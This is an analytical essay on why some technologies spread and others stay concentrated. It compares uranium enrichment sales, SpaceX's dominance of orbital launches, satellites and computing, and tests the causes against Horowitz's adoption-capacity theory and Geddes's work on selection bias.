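Countries that want nuclear power have a much simpler option than building centrifuges, because they can buy enrichment from four companies that sell it worldwide. In the early 2020s Russia's Rosatom had a little over 40 per cent of world capacity, Urenco had around 30 per cent, and China's CNNC and France's Orano had somewhat over 10 per cent each. On those rough figures the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index is about 3,000, so the market is very concentrated, though less so than contract chipmaking. Governments own all or most of each company.

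Buyers once had less choice. In the 1950s and 1960s, a country without its own enrichment plant could in practice buy enriched uranium only from a major nuclear power, chiefly the United States or the Soviet Union. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders because it feared it could not meet demand, which gave other countries more reason to enrich their own.

For a country with one or two reactors, enriching its own uranium costs more than it is worth. A one-gigawatt reactor needs 120,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, which would have cost about $19 million at the 2010 price and about $7 million at the 2016 price. The reactor generates roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, worth $320 million at 4 cents each, so enrichment costs between 2 and 6 per cent of the value of the electricity. Even if a country could halve its enrichment bill by building its own plant, it would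 save at most $10 million a year per reactor, before paying for the plant.

The simple centrifuge in Kemp's argument would be of little use for making reactor fuel. Fuelling one large reactor would take at least 120,000 of the earliest machines, about a hundred times the number needed with Urenco's best of 2004. That improvement took Urenco about three decades, and a newcomer would have to repeat much of the work or persuade an established company to sell it machines. But a basic centrifuge may be good enough to enrich uranium for a weapon, which is why other governments are suspicious when a country with few reactors builds a plant full of them.

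No cheaper process has opened the market to newcomers either. Acton writes in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that the American company USEC worked with the Australian firm Silex on laser enrichment, then decided in 2003 that it was too expensive and went back to centrifuges.

Some buyers of nuclear technology also agree not to enrich uranium. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* reports that some members of Congress want to make this a condition of buying American nuclear technology. Sellers of raw uranium often require the buyer to ask permission before enriching it at home. Kemp expects countries to resist a general ban on enrichment more than they resisted the campaign against reprocessing, because reprocessing never made economic sense and a national enrichment plant sometimes does.

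The alternatives to a ban include fuel banks, which would guarantee supplies to a country whose seller cut it off, and plants owned jointly by several countries. Kemp warns that the host government could seize a shared plant and start making weapons material within days, and that foreign staff could become hostages who deter an attack. Taking part in a legitimate plant could also give a country cover for centrifuge research, which it could then use to build a second plant in secret.

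## Why did launches get cheaper while one firm came to carry most of the traffic?

Rockets, like enrichment plants, started out as part of the nuclear arms race. A Soviet intercontinental missile launched Sputnik, and at first only governments could pay for anything similar. The United States spent about $25 billion on the Apollo Moon programme between 1960 and 1973, well over $200 billion in today's money. When Apollo 11 landed in 1969, only the Soviet Union, the United States and France had put a satellite into orbit on their own rockets.

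About ten countries or groups of countries can now launch satellites into orbit. Japan and China first did so in 1970, and India, Israel, Iran, North Korea and South Korea followed later. Russia inherited the Soviet rockets, and European countries built the Ariane rockets together. Britain launched a single satellite in 1971, on a rocket it had already decided to cancel. Terzi and Nicoli count 16 spacefaring entities, but their list includes Brazil, whose launcher never reached orbit.

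Private firms came later still, starting in 1990, when the American company Orbital Sciences flew the first privately developed rocket to reach orbit. SpaceX reached orbit in 2008, and more than ten firms have now done so, many of them Chinese. Some did not last, including Virgin Orbit, which launched rockets from under the wing of a jumbo jet and went bankrupt in 2023.

Most of these countries and firms carry very little. Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026) adds up the payloads in the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell's launch catalogue. Rockets from outside the United States, Russia, China, Europe, Japan and India have put a total of 18 tonnes into orbit since 1957. SpaceX's Falcon rockets flew 165 times in 2025, averaging 14 tonnes a launch.

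### How far the cost of reaching orbit fell

Terzi and Nicoli gathered data on 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025 and calculated the average cost of sending a kilogram to low Earth orbit, the zone up to about 2,000 kilometres where most satellites fly. In 2024 dollars, the cost fell from $87,023 in 1960 to around $20,000 by the early 1970s. It then stopped falling for about two decades, and rose slightly after NASA retired the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. It began to fall again in the early 1990s and reached $3,868 in 2025.

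At the estimated learning rate of 21.2 per cent for the whole period, a 22-fold fall in cost takes about 13 doublings of the total payload ever launched, because 0.788 multiplied by itself 13 times is roughly 1/22. Thirteen doublings is an increase of more than 8,000 times. McDowell's catalogue gives a total of about 46,000 tonnes to date, so the starting total would have to be less than 6 tonnes. But the Soviet Union put three test capsules of about 4.5 tonnes each into orbit in 1960 alone, so the total has doubled fewer than 12 times since then. Even 12 doublings would bring the cost down only to about $5,000.

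This check is rough because the catalogue and the study measure payload differently, but it suggests that no single rate describes the whole period. Terzi and Nicoli also found different rates when they split their data at the end of the Cold War, with the cost falling by about 17 per cent per doubling before 1989 and by about 44 per cent afterwards.

They take the difference as a sign that international cooperation and private business later did more to cut costs than rivalry between states had. That may be right, but learning explains only a small part of the 44 per cent. So much had already gone into orbit by 1989 that the total has doubled only a few times since, and the calculation attributes the whole fall in launch costs, including the savings from reusable boosters, to those few doublings. Within a single family of rockets, the rate after the Cold War was about 8 per cent.

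Until the mid-1990s the average launch cost fell only because payloads moved to cheaper rockets, while costs within rocket families were rising. Governments tried many designs and flew few of them often enough to get better at building them. Since then costs within families have fallen too, but the move to cheaper rockets has lowered the average more.

A hypothetical example shows why this also concentrates the industry. Suppose one rocket costs $10,000 a kilogram and another costs $3,000. If the cheaper rocket carries 10 per cent of the world's payload, the average is $9,300. If its share rises to 80 per cent, the average falls by more than half, to $4,400, although neither rocket has become cheaper. SpaceX's share of the mass reaching orbit rose by about that much, from under 10 per cent in 2014 to nearly 80 per cent in 2025, according to *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi,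 2026).

### What the average leaves out

Terzi and Nicoli count the cost of building each rocket but not the cost of designing it, which can be large. Vulcan, a recent rocket from the American launch company ULA (United Launch Alliance), cost around $8 billion to develop, according to Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026) in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*. Development adds $80 million to the cost of each launch if Vulcan flies 100 times and $400 million if it flies 20 times. Leaving out development therefore understates costs most for rockets that flew only a few times, as many of the early government designs did. Including it would probably make the long-run fall in cost look steeper.

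The study also assumes every rocket flew full, which explains why published tonnages for 2025 disagree. The Bennett School of Public Policy reports about 4,900 tonnes sent into orbit that year, while Kadoa's count from the launch records is 2,867 tonnes, of which SpaceX carried 2,330.

The extra tonnes show up in the average load per launch. If SpaceX had carried 75 per cent of 4,900 tonnes, its 165 launches would have averaged about 22 tonnes each, but the launch records show 14. A Falcon 9 can lift little more than 22 tonnes even if it throws its booster away, and SpaceX normally saves some of the fuel to land the booster. Other companies' rockets often fly to higher orbits, where they can carry much less, and the study converts those flights into what the rocket could have lifted to low orbit.

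Dividing the same spending by the 2,867 tonnes delivered gives an average cost of about $6,600 a kilogram in 2025. Older rockets also flew partly empty, so this correction raises the earlier figures and may not change the size of the fall much.

### Government contracts

When SpaceX began its rise, the American launch market had only one other supplier. Boeing and Lockheed Martin had competed for government launches until 2006, when they merged their rocket businesses to form United Launch Alliance (ULA). The Federal Trade Commission allowed the merger because the Defense Department expected a single workforce, launching more often, to be more reliable. From 2007 to 2016 the government had to rely on ULA for its most sensitive launches.

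NASA helped pay for a competitor, SpaceX. Su and colleagues report that the agency gave it a $396 million development contract, which partly funded the Falcon rockets. In 2008 SpaceX won another contract, worth $1.6 billion, to deliver supplies to the International Space Station, but only after its small first rocket, the Falcon 1, reached orbit on the fourth attempt. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, later said that the company had almost no money left and that another failure would have ended it.

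Military contracts took longer, as the Falcon 9 was not certified for national security launches until May 2015. SpaceX then won its first Air Force satellite launch by bidding 40 per cent less than ULA, which responded by cutting its own prices by as much as a third and announcing the Vulcan rocket.

Government buyers have a reason besides price to favour a rocket that flies often, because it is less likely to fail. Su and colleagues examined 1,934 government launches from 1985 to 2024 and found that doubling the number of times a rocket family had flown in the previous two years raised its chance of success by about 1.3 percentage points, which removes roughly a third of expected failures. An early GPS III navigation satellite cost about $500 million, against around $65 million for a Falcon 9 launch, so the added reliability would be worth about $6.6 million, or a tenth of the launch price.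 A company with many launches can therefore win more of them even at the same price.

Su and colleagues also built a model of the American industry in which firms gain know-how with each launch and lose it when they stop flying. In the model, SpaceX's entry doubles the probability that ULA will want to develop a cheaper rocket, and the 2006 merger benefits the government because experience with one ULA rocket improves the other. They had no data on the companies' launch costs, so they took the rate at which experience lowers costs from industry sources instead of estimating it. Their result on competition fits ULA's decision to replace its Atlas V, but ULA had another reason to do so. The Atlas V used Russian engines, which became politically awkward after Russia invaded Crimea in 2014.

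The model also shows how a buyer can keep two suppliers going. Each company tends to compete too little for launches that would give it experience, and a government can make up for this by buying from the weaker company now to have a better choice later. American agencies may do this, but they have no duty to do it for every company. When the Air Force decided in 2019 to give contracts to only two providers, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, complained that this would discourage others from investing. The Government Accountability Office rejected the complaint.

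### Why reusable boosters need many flights

For about fifty years nearly every rocket flew once and then fell into the sea or burned up. Engineers knew this was wasteful, but reusing a rocket pays only if it flies often. Marcuzzi and Terzi describe the problem as circular. Customers bought few launches because prices were high, and prices stayed high because nobody reused rockets.

Whether reusing a booster saves money depends strongly on how often the company launches, as an invented example shows. Suppose a booster, the large first stage that powers the early part of the climb, costs $30 million to build. A company that lands it and flies it ten times spends $3 million a flight on the booster and perhaps $5 million to recover and check it, which saves $22 million a flight. But the company first has to spend $1 billion developing the system, and then $100 million a year on ships, crews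 and buildings.

| Launches a year | Saved on boosters | Left after yearly costs | Time to recover $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $110 million | $10 million | 100 years |
| 15 | $330 million | $230 million | Just over 4 years |
| 50 | $1.1 billion | $1 billion | 1 year |

Reusing boosters also makes it hard to keep a factory busy when launches are few. Europe launched eight rockets in 2025, and if each booster lasted ten flights, its builders would need to make less than one a year, leaving skilled workers and suppliers with almost nothing to do.

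The Space Shuttle is the best evidence that reuse alone does not make launches cheaper. NASA designed it to fly repeatedly, but it flew only 135 times between 1981 and 2011, fewer than five times a year, and needed a great deal of work after each flight. The average cost of reaching orbit barely changed in the shuttle's first decade.

One advantage SpaceX had when it tried reuse again was the size and cost of its rocket. Marcuzzi and Terzi point out that a company wastes more money when it throws away a larger, more expensive rocket, so recovering even a few Falcon 9 boosters soon repaid the engineering costs. SpaceX landed its first booster in December 2015 and flew a used one in March 2017 to launch a satellite for the operator SES.

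### Starlink and captive demand

Even with cheaper rockets, outside customers wanted far fewer launches than SpaceX could offer. SpaceX became its own biggest customer by building Starlink, a broadband service that needs thousands of satellites in low orbit, which it has launched on its own rockets since 2019. Economists call demand from a firm's own other business captive demand. SpaceX fills its rockets mostly with its own payloads, whereas TSMC fills its chip factories with other companies' orders.

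Starlink accounted for 72 per cent of SpaceX's launches in 2025, according to Marcuzzi and Terzi, and 84 per cent of the mass SpaceX carried, according to Kadoa. Starlink also earned about $4.4 billion in profit that year, which SpaceX can spend on new rockets. By comparison, SpaceX's whole launch business took in $962 million in the second quarter of 2026, when it flew 38 times, including ten for outside customers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

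According to launch records, the world sent 909 tonnes into orbit in 2025, excluding Starlink. SpaceX carried about 372 tonnes of this for its customers, or 41 per cent, and other companies and governments carried 537. With Starlink included, SpaceX's share was 81 per cent. Without Starlink, SpaceX would still be by far the biggest launcher, but its share might be below 41 per cent, because it would have flown perhaps 46 times instead of 165 and each launch would probably have cost more.

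The satellites may also make it harder for others to build similar networks. Marcuzzi and Terzi say that SpaceX has close to 10,000 satellites in orbit and plans 42,000, which will use up good orbits and radio frequencies that later networks would need. That affects rival satellite operators first, but it also affects rocket companies, which would need their own networks to copy SpaceX's method.

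### How large SpaceX's share is

Estimates of SpaceX's share of the mass reaching orbit range from 75 to 86 per cent, but they cover different periods and do not all measure the same thing.

| SpaceX's share | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 75% | "Currently", in a July 2026 article | What the rockets could have carried | Terzi and Nicoli |
| Close to 80% | 2025 | The same data | Marcuzzi and Terzi |
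| 81% | 2025 | Estimated mass delivered | Kadoa |
| About 77% | January to mid-November 2026 | Estimated mass delivered | Worked out from Kadoa's figures |
| 86% | First quarter of 2026 | Kilograms to orbit | Jurvetson |

The highest figure comes from the investor Steve Jurvetson's post *The Q1 Rocket Report is out* (2026), which also gives SpaceX 99 per cent of the American market. That figure covers a single quarter, in which launches by China, Russia and other American companies all fell, so the launch records for most of the year are a better guide. Kadoa reports that Starlink made up 59 per cent of everything the world launched in 2026 up to 14 November, and 77 per cent of what SpaceX launched. Dividing the first share by the second gives SpaceX about 77 per cent of the world total.

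McDowell warns users to treat the masses in his catalogue with caution, and about a third of this year's Falcon entries are early estimates. SpaceX's own count also differs from the catalogue's. In the first half of 2026 the company carried 908 tonnes for itself and 132 for customers, according to figures The Primer Desk takes from SpaceX's quarterly filing, so 87 per cent of the mass was its own. Some of the difference may come from what each count treats as a customer's payload, for example whether it includes the capsule that carries supplies to the space station.

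Tonnage also doesn't reflect how much harder some orbits are to reach. About 79 per cent of Europe's payload has gone towards geostationary orbit, which is far above low orbit, and a rocket can carry only about half as much there as to low orbit. If each of those tonnes counted double, Europe's total since 1965 would be about 2,800 tonnes instead of 1,565, still not much more than SpaceX launched in 2025 alone.

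Launch is more concentrated than any other market discussed so far. The leading firm's 81 per cent share adds more than 6,500 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, compared with about 5,200 for TSMC's share of contract chipmaking.

### Cost and price

A fall in the average cost of launches does not automatically lower the price customers pay. Terzi and Nicoli warn that a company close to a monopoly has good reason to charge more than it needs to, and they cite Kim's *Counting stars and costs* (2025) as early evidence. Kim found that NASA paid 2.82 per cent more for its launches each year, a rate that doubles the price in about 25 years. NASA's prices may be a poor guide to what a communications company pays, because NASA requires a long record of successful flights before it will put an expensive spacecraft on a rocket.

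Buying in bulk has not lowered the government's prices much either. The Air Force paid SpaceX $96.5 million to launch one GPS satellite in 2017 and about $96.7 million each for three more the following year. Across all the government contracts they studied, Su and colleagues found that doubling the number of launches in a purchase cut the price of each by about 5 per cent, an effect small enough to be due to chance.

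By 2026 many customers worried less about price than about getting a launch at all. Foust (2026), in *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9*, reports that executives at an industry conference in September called it effectively impossible to buy a Falcon 9 for a commercial mission. Earlier that year SpaceX had stopped taking bookings for shared launches beyond late 2028 or early 2029. In the prospectus for its public share sale, SpaceX told investors that "we expect Falcon 9 launches to decrease over time". It wants to keep the rocket for specialised work, such as carrying astronauts and military satellites, and move everything else to Starship, a much larger rocket designed to be fully reusable.

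Terzi and Nicoli expect Starship to cost about $1,000 a kilogram to fly at first and perhaps less than $500 within a few years. But SpaceX will need many of the early flights for its own satellites and for NASA's Moon programme. According to Foust, the first Starships also have a narrow slot for a door, which suits the flat satellites SpaceX builds but not the bulkier ones most operators buy. SpaceX has offered a version with a larger door, though it is unclear how readily customers could book it.

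The cheapest launches in the world may therefore not be for sale. Canales (2026), in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative*, argues that launch capacity has replaced money and radio spectrum as the main limit on new satellite networks. In *I booked the first used Falcon 9 booster* (*Fortune*, 2026), Martin Halliwell asks where satellite operators will go when SpaceX retires the Falcon 9. Many of these operators compete with SpaceX's Starlink, so they depend on a rival for launches.

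The shortage has begun to show in the totals. The number of launches licensed by the US Federal Aviation Administration fell in the 2026 fiscal year, according to SatNews' *FAA Licensed Launches Decline in FY2026* (2026). Kadoa's figures imply that about 2,200 tonnes had reached orbit worldwide by mid-November, on course for roughly 2,500 in the full year, down from 2,867 in 2025. The figures exclude Starship, so the true drop may be smaller. Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast, by contrast, assumes that payload grows by about 13 per cent a year, with the cost falling to about $1,600 a kilogram by 2030 and $300 by 2040.

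### What did spread

Many more people and organisations use space than in the 1960s, though few can reach it on their own. More than eighty countries have had a satellite in orbit. According to the Bennett School, 78 per cent of satellites in 2022 were mainly commercial, while governments ran 8 per cent and the military 7 per cent. Marcuzzi and Terzi count tens of thousands of private space start-ups worldwide, most of which will never build a rocket.

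Small satellites made this possible as much as cheap rockets did. In 1999 two Californian universities published a standard for satellites made of ten-centimetre cubes, which students could build from ordinary electronics. Satellites that small take up little of a rocket, so their owners can share a launch with dozens of others, and companies now specialise in arranging this. Foust reports that Portal Space Systems, a small American company, recently bought a Falcon 9 launch for its first spacecraft and is selling the spare room through a broker. Ten satellites for a communications company called Kepler will go up on the same flight.

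Computer chips spread in the same way, with thousands of companies designing processors and sharing a few factories. This arrangement leaves users in a weak position if the shared supplier loses interest. Small satellites relied heavily on shared Falcon 9 flights, and Starship would be too big for that job.

Satellite figures also overstate how widely ownership has spread. The world has launched more objects in the last five years than in the previous fifty, but most of them belong to SpaceX. The company says its roughly 9,600 Starlink satellites made up about 75 per cent of all active manoeuvrable satellites at the end of March 2026 (New Space Economy, *What Is Starlink's Financial Performance*, 2026). Starlink's share of all working satellites is lower, because many small satellites have no engine.

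The total mass reaching orbit has grown by about 31 per cent a year since 2020, on Terzi and Nicoli's figures. Without Starlink, it rose from 568 tonnes in 2021 to 909 in 2025, or about 12 per cent a year.

### Whether rivals can catch up

SpaceX told investors that its 2015 booster landing gave it "at least a 10-year lead over the industry". The claim was nearly exact, even though companies have reason to exaggerate before selling shares. Blue Origin first landed the booster of an orbital rocket, its New Glenn, in November 2025. SpaceX's lead in reuse was therefore a little under ten years for landing a booster, and longer for landing one every few days.

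There are good reasons to think the next ten years could be different. Rivals now know that reuse works and roughly how to do it. Some have rich owners who can wait for a return. The Aerospace Corporation (2026), which advises the American government, notes that both SpaceX and Blue Origin are spending large amounts of private money on very large rockets. The launch shortage has also left customers who can pay but can't find a launch. Terzi and Nicoli put the initial cost of Blue Origin's New Glenn at about $1,500 a kilogram, well below today's average. Blue Origin hopes to fly an enlarged version more than 100 times a year but has not given a date.

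Amazon could supply some of the demand. It is building a broadband network, Amazon Leo, that needs many launches, and it has good reason not to depend on Starlink's owner for them. Such a network can have customers before it secures enough launches, as the title of SatNews' *A Second LEO Network Has Paying Customers and a Launch Problem* (2026) suggests.

So far 2026 has been a bad year for the companies that might carry those satellites. In late May, one of Blue Origin's New Glenn rockets blew up at its Florida launch site and damaged the pad (Spaceflight Now, *Blue Origin vows to resume New Glenn flights by year's end*, 2026). The company has since moved its target for the next flight to January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports*, 2026). ULA's Vulcan was out of service for part of the year, and on 15 November a Vulcan failed and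 lost 40 Amazon Leo satellites. That was ULA's first loss of a payload (Dominik, *Vulcan Failure Reflects an Industry in Disarray*, 2026).

Rocket Lab, which already flies a small rocket called Electron, has delayed the first launch of its larger, partly reusable Neutron to 2027 because of a manufacturing problem (Wall, 2026, *Rocket Lab pushes 1st launch of next-gen Neutron rocket to 2027*). Meanwhile, SpaceX caught the upper stage of a Starship for the first time, which Aviation Week's *The Space Launch Bottleneck* (2026) calls momentous. SpaceX recovers only the booster and nose cone of its Falcon 9, so reusing the upper stage as well would take it further ahead.

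Su and colleagues found that reliability depends on recent flights, so a company that stops flying during delays like these loses months and also some of the experience that would win it contracts.

SpaceX is taking a risk too. It plans to replace a rocket that has flown successfully hundreds of times with one that has flown 15 times, and customers who must move to a new rocket anyway can consider a competitor's. IBM took a similar risk with the System/360 and kept its customers partly by making a new machine run old programs. The Starship with the larger door could also help SpaceX keep its customers, if enough of its flights are open to other satellite operators.

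In *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market*, Zou and Burch expect SpaceX's rivals to specialise in particular orbits and kinds of payload rather than try to match its price per kilogram, leaving a more fragmented market. Rocket Lab already does this with its Electron rocket, which takes a small satellite to the exact orbit its owner wants instead of dropping it off with dozens of others. Such specialists could stay in business without taking much of SpaceX's tonnage, because small satellites weigh so little.

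Governments may also keep SpaceX's rivals in business even if they charge more. Terzi and Nicoli expect countries to worry about depending on one American company and to pay for their own rockets, as they did in the Cold War. That would increase the number of launchers but slow the fall in average cost, since payloads would stay on expensive rockets. Marcuzzi and Terzi add that Washington is unlikely to restrain SpaceX while it needs the company to compete with China. NASA's early efforts to preserve competition did not stop SpaceX from reaching 94 per cent of American launch mass in 2025.

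China is the most likely source of a rival on SpaceX's scale. Its state-owned launch company, CASC, carried 93 per cent of Chinese payload in 2025, and the country plans broadband networks of thousands of satellites, which would give its rockets captive demand, as Starlink does for SpaceX's. The private company LandSpace and the state programme each flew a new rocket with a recoverable booster in December 2025. Both rockets reached orbit, but their boosters crashed, and in July 2026 Terzi and Nicoli still described China's reusable rockets as prototypes. If one of them succeeds, SpaceX's share of the world total will fall, but most Western satellite operators will not benefit, because American export rules bar satellites with American parts from Chinese rockets.

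## What separated the activities that spread from those that stayed concentrated?

Even if China produces a rival to SpaceX, launching rockets will probably remain far more concentrated than operating satellites. Computing and enrichment have had similar splits, so comparing single activities makes more sense than comparing whole technologies.

The table below compares seven activities. The fourth column gives the number of years from the first success until the activity was widely available, meaning that about ten companies or countries could do it. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, and several of the dates are approximate.

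| Activity | Main barrier | What changed it | Years to wide availability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making mainframes | Design costs and customers' existing programs | Small computers took over much of the work | About 15 | IBM leads, and most rivals have left |
| Making small computers | No cheap processor | The microprocessor, then Intel and Microsoft parts that anyone could buy | Under 20 | Hundreds of makers |
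| Making advanced chips | Factory costs and know-how | Both barriers rose | No early count, but 25 makers by 2002 | Three makers |
| Building centrifuges | Unreliable machines, then secrecy and lack of motive | Zippe's published reports | 15 to 20 | Twenty countries succeeded, and most stopped short of a bomb |
| Selling enrichment | Efficient machines and little to gain | The centrifuge made smaller plants economic | Not reached | Four sellers |
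| Launching rockets | Development costs and too few flights | Government money, then reusable boosters | 55 to 65 | About ten countries or groups, but one firm carries about 80 per cent of the mass |
| Operating satellites | Cost of the satellite and the launch | Launches for sale, then small standard satellites | 13 | More than eighty countries, though SpaceX owns most of the newer satellites |

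Ten countries had put a satellite into orbit by 1970: the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Italy, France, Australia, West Germany, Japan and China. American rockets carried the first satellites of five of them. It took about half a century longer for ten countries to launch satellites themselves, because each had to develop its own rocket.

Mainframes reached about ten makers almost as quickly as satellites reached ten operators, if European and Japanese firms are counted alongside IBM and its seven American rivals. Most of those makers later left the business, so how fast an activity attracts newcomers is a poor guide to how many will remain.

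### Testing four causes

Four explanations recur in the three histories: a cheaper method appeared, customers wanted small versions, the leader learned from high volume and supplied its own demand, or governments restricted the technology or did not want it.

| Activity | Cheaper method | Demand for small versions | Leader's volume and own demand | Government limits or lack of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
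| Making mainframes | Yes | Yes | Volume only | No |
| Making small computers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Making advanced chips | Yes | Yes | Mostly volume | Recent limits |
| Building centrifuges | Yes | No | No | Both |
| Selling enrichment | Yes | Little | Partly | Both |
| Launching rockets | Yes | Yes | Both | Few |
| Operating satellites | Yes | Yes | Both | Few |

A cheaper method appeared in every row of the table, including those that ended with three or four producers, so cheaper methods alone cannot explain why the outcomes differ. Whether the method made starting cheaper matters more. The microprocessor let hobbyists build a computer from a kit, and a centrifuge plant can be profitable at a fifth of the size of France's old diffusion plant. But cheaper transistors needed factories that now cost $10 billion or more, and reusable boosters save money only for a company that launches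 often. Enrichment doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because starting became cheaper and there are still only four sellers.

Demand for small versions explains the spread of small computers and small satellites well. It does not explain what happened with chips, because phone makers wanted small, efficient processors that only the most expensive factories could make. It does not explain rockets either, because owners of small satellites mostly bought shared rides on a large Falcon 9, which gave SpaceX more business. Governments built small centrifuges for their own purposes, so they needed no customers.

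The way small computers overtook big ones resembles Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, which many managers treat as a general rule. In this theory, established firms improve their products beyond what most customers need, newcomers enter with something simpler, and the established firms fail to respond even though they could. King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked about eighty experts to check 77 examples from Christensen's books (King, 2017, *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*). Only seven fitted all the theory's premises and its predicted result. In nearly 80 per cent of the examples, products had never exceeded what mainstream customers wanted, and in almost 40 per cent newcomers did not displace the leaders.

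Christensen chose those examples himself, so the sample should have favoured his theory. King accepts that disruption sometimes happens, but thinks that old commitments and changing economies of scale often explain a leader's troubles better. IBM does not fit the theory neatly either. Its personal computer was very successful at first, but other companies owned its key parts.

High volume helped most of the leading producers. Captive demand, meaning demand from a producer's own businesses, is a less reliable explanation for their success. It made SpaceX much bigger, but IBM and TSMC came to dominate by selling to others. Intel made chips mainly for its own products and still lost its technical lead. Starlink's size hasn't stopped others from operating satellites, since a university with a ten-centimetre satellite isn't competing for the same customers.

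Government restriction and lack of interest are separate causes of concentration, as the centrifuge shows. Secrecy and export rules delayed some countries and exposed others, but twenty countries still acquired the machine. Most of them stopped short of a bomb because they had little reason to build one. Restriction cannot explain the concentration of chipmaking, because the number of leading manufacturers had already fallen from 25 to three before the toughest export rules. Governments often supported rocket development rather than restricting it, and paid for launchers that made no commercial sense.

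The best single predictor of whether an activity spreads is the smallest outlay that gets a newcomer a useful result. A handful of Australians developed a centrifuge, and students can build a satellite, whereas a new leading-edge chipmaker needs tens of billions of dollars before its first sale. This rule does not work for enrichment, because a rich country could afford a plant but would save little by building one. It also leaves out the difficulty of winning mainframe customers, since a rival with a computer as good as IBM's still had to persuade them to rewrite their programs.

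### Horowitz on money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a military innovation spreads more slowly the more money it requires and the more an organisation has to change to use it. Both factors affect which states adopt the innovation, and so how it alters the balance of power. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organizational change. Britain invented them, but Horowitz explains in a 2018 article that its admirals had built their careers on battleships and at first wanted planes mainly as spotters for the big guns. The United States and Japan were less committed to battleships and saw that a carrier could strike on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Most countries have preferred to buy submarines and anti-ship missiles,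 which threaten carriers for much less money.

Suicide bombing costs little money, so it shows the effect of organisation alone. Older groups that had succeeded by other means, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did. Horowitz thinks the main obstacle to nuclear weapons is money, and that this obstacle has shrunk as knowledge spread and more scientists gained experience. A state can also pay for a nuclear programme gradually, whereas an aircraft carrier is useless until it is finished.

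The theory fits several of the seven activities. Rockets were expensive and took half a century or more to reach ten countries, but a country could avoid most of the cost by buying a launch. Chipmaking also fits, since the number of manufacturers fell as the price of a factory rose. Small computers were cheap, but their users had to reorganise their work, and Bresnahan and Greenstein found that the sites with the most complicated systems were the slowest to leave their mainframes.

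Centrifuges are harder to classify. Horowitz rates the organisational barriers to nuclear weapons as low, but bad management appears to be why Libya's centrifuge programme failed. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as an organisational barrier. Horowitz has in mind changes such as an army giving up its old way of fighting. Building a centrifuge does not require that, but it does require a competent research team.

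The theory is weakest at explaining who sells enrichment. Japan or Sweden could afford a new plant, and building one would not disrupt any powerful institution. Horowitz says that many states capable of building weapons chose instead to rely on the United States and accept the obligations of an alliance. Buyers of reactor fuel have also chosen to rely on others, but they did so because buying is good enough, not because they lacked money or the right organisation. The theory may help explain why ten countries or groups have rockets, but it does not explain market shares, such as why SpaceX carries about four-fifths of the load.

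Horowitz adds that technologies with commercial uses generally spread faster than purely military ones. Railways spread quickly because businesses wanted them, while stealth aircraft have stayed with a few states. Computing fits this pattern, but enrichment fits it only in part, because its commercial use lets a country build a plant openly and its military use leads other governments to object.

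A big improvement in a technology can help followers catch up, even when it raises the cost of competing. The dreadnought, a new kind of battleship, made older fleets obsolete, and Germany gained on Britain because it had less to replace. EUV lithography similarly helped TSMC and Samsung end Intel's lead in chipmaking.

The organisational half of the theory is difficult to test because, without an agreed measure of rigidity, it is easy to call an organisation rigid after it has failed. Critics on the academic forum H-Diplo object that Horowitz measures a terrorist group's rigidity by its age, and argue that size would be a better measure. IBM was both older and larger than most of the firms that overtook it, so its case doesn't help choose between the two measures.

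### What three famous cases can prove

Mainframes, uranium enrichment and spaceflight are famous because they began on a vast scale and then changed the world. Technologies that started out expensive and were never widely adopted get less attention. For example, laser enrichment never replaced centrifuges, and Britain and France built only 20 Concordes. Three successes cannot show how often an expensive technology becomes cheap, let alone how often it spreads.

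*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how misleading it can be to study only cases that share an outcome. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast while their governments kept trade unions weak, and many concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 per cent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.

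Looking only at small computers and satellites would lead to the same error here. Both had cheaper methods, which would suggest that cheaper methods spread a technology, but the pattern disappears when chips and rockets are included. The seven activities are also not independent tests, since small computers depended on chips and satellites depend on rockets.

The year in which a history ends can also mislead. Geddes's example is the economist Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile up to 1961. Inflation had fallen from 84 per cent in 1955 to 10 per cent or less in the study's last two years, and Hirschman argued that competing groups would learn in time that pushing up prices was futile. When Geddes extended the figures to 1972, before hyperinflation set in, the two low years looked like an exception, probably the work of one conservative government.

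In all three histories, whether an activity appears to be spreading or concentrated depends on the year the account ends. In 1970 IBM had most of the computer market, and Grosch's law seemed to explain why its dominance would last. Chipmaking had 25 companies at the leading edge in 2002. In 2014 SpaceX launched less than 10 per cent of the mass reaching orbit, so a history of rockets written then could reasonably have described an activity that was spreading. The present is also an arbitrary place to stop, and SpaceX's 80 per cent share may look as temporary in 2040 as IBM's does now.

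Some arguments about selection bias come from confusion over which outcome is being studied, as Collier and Mahoney point out in *Insights and Pitfalls*. The answer to "Did rockets spread?" depends on whether it refers to the number of countries that can reach orbit or the share of payload that the largest firm carries. Fixing the outcome in advance removes that confusion, but the choice of cases still matters. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) simulated different rules for choosing cases and found some far more reliable than others for finding causes.

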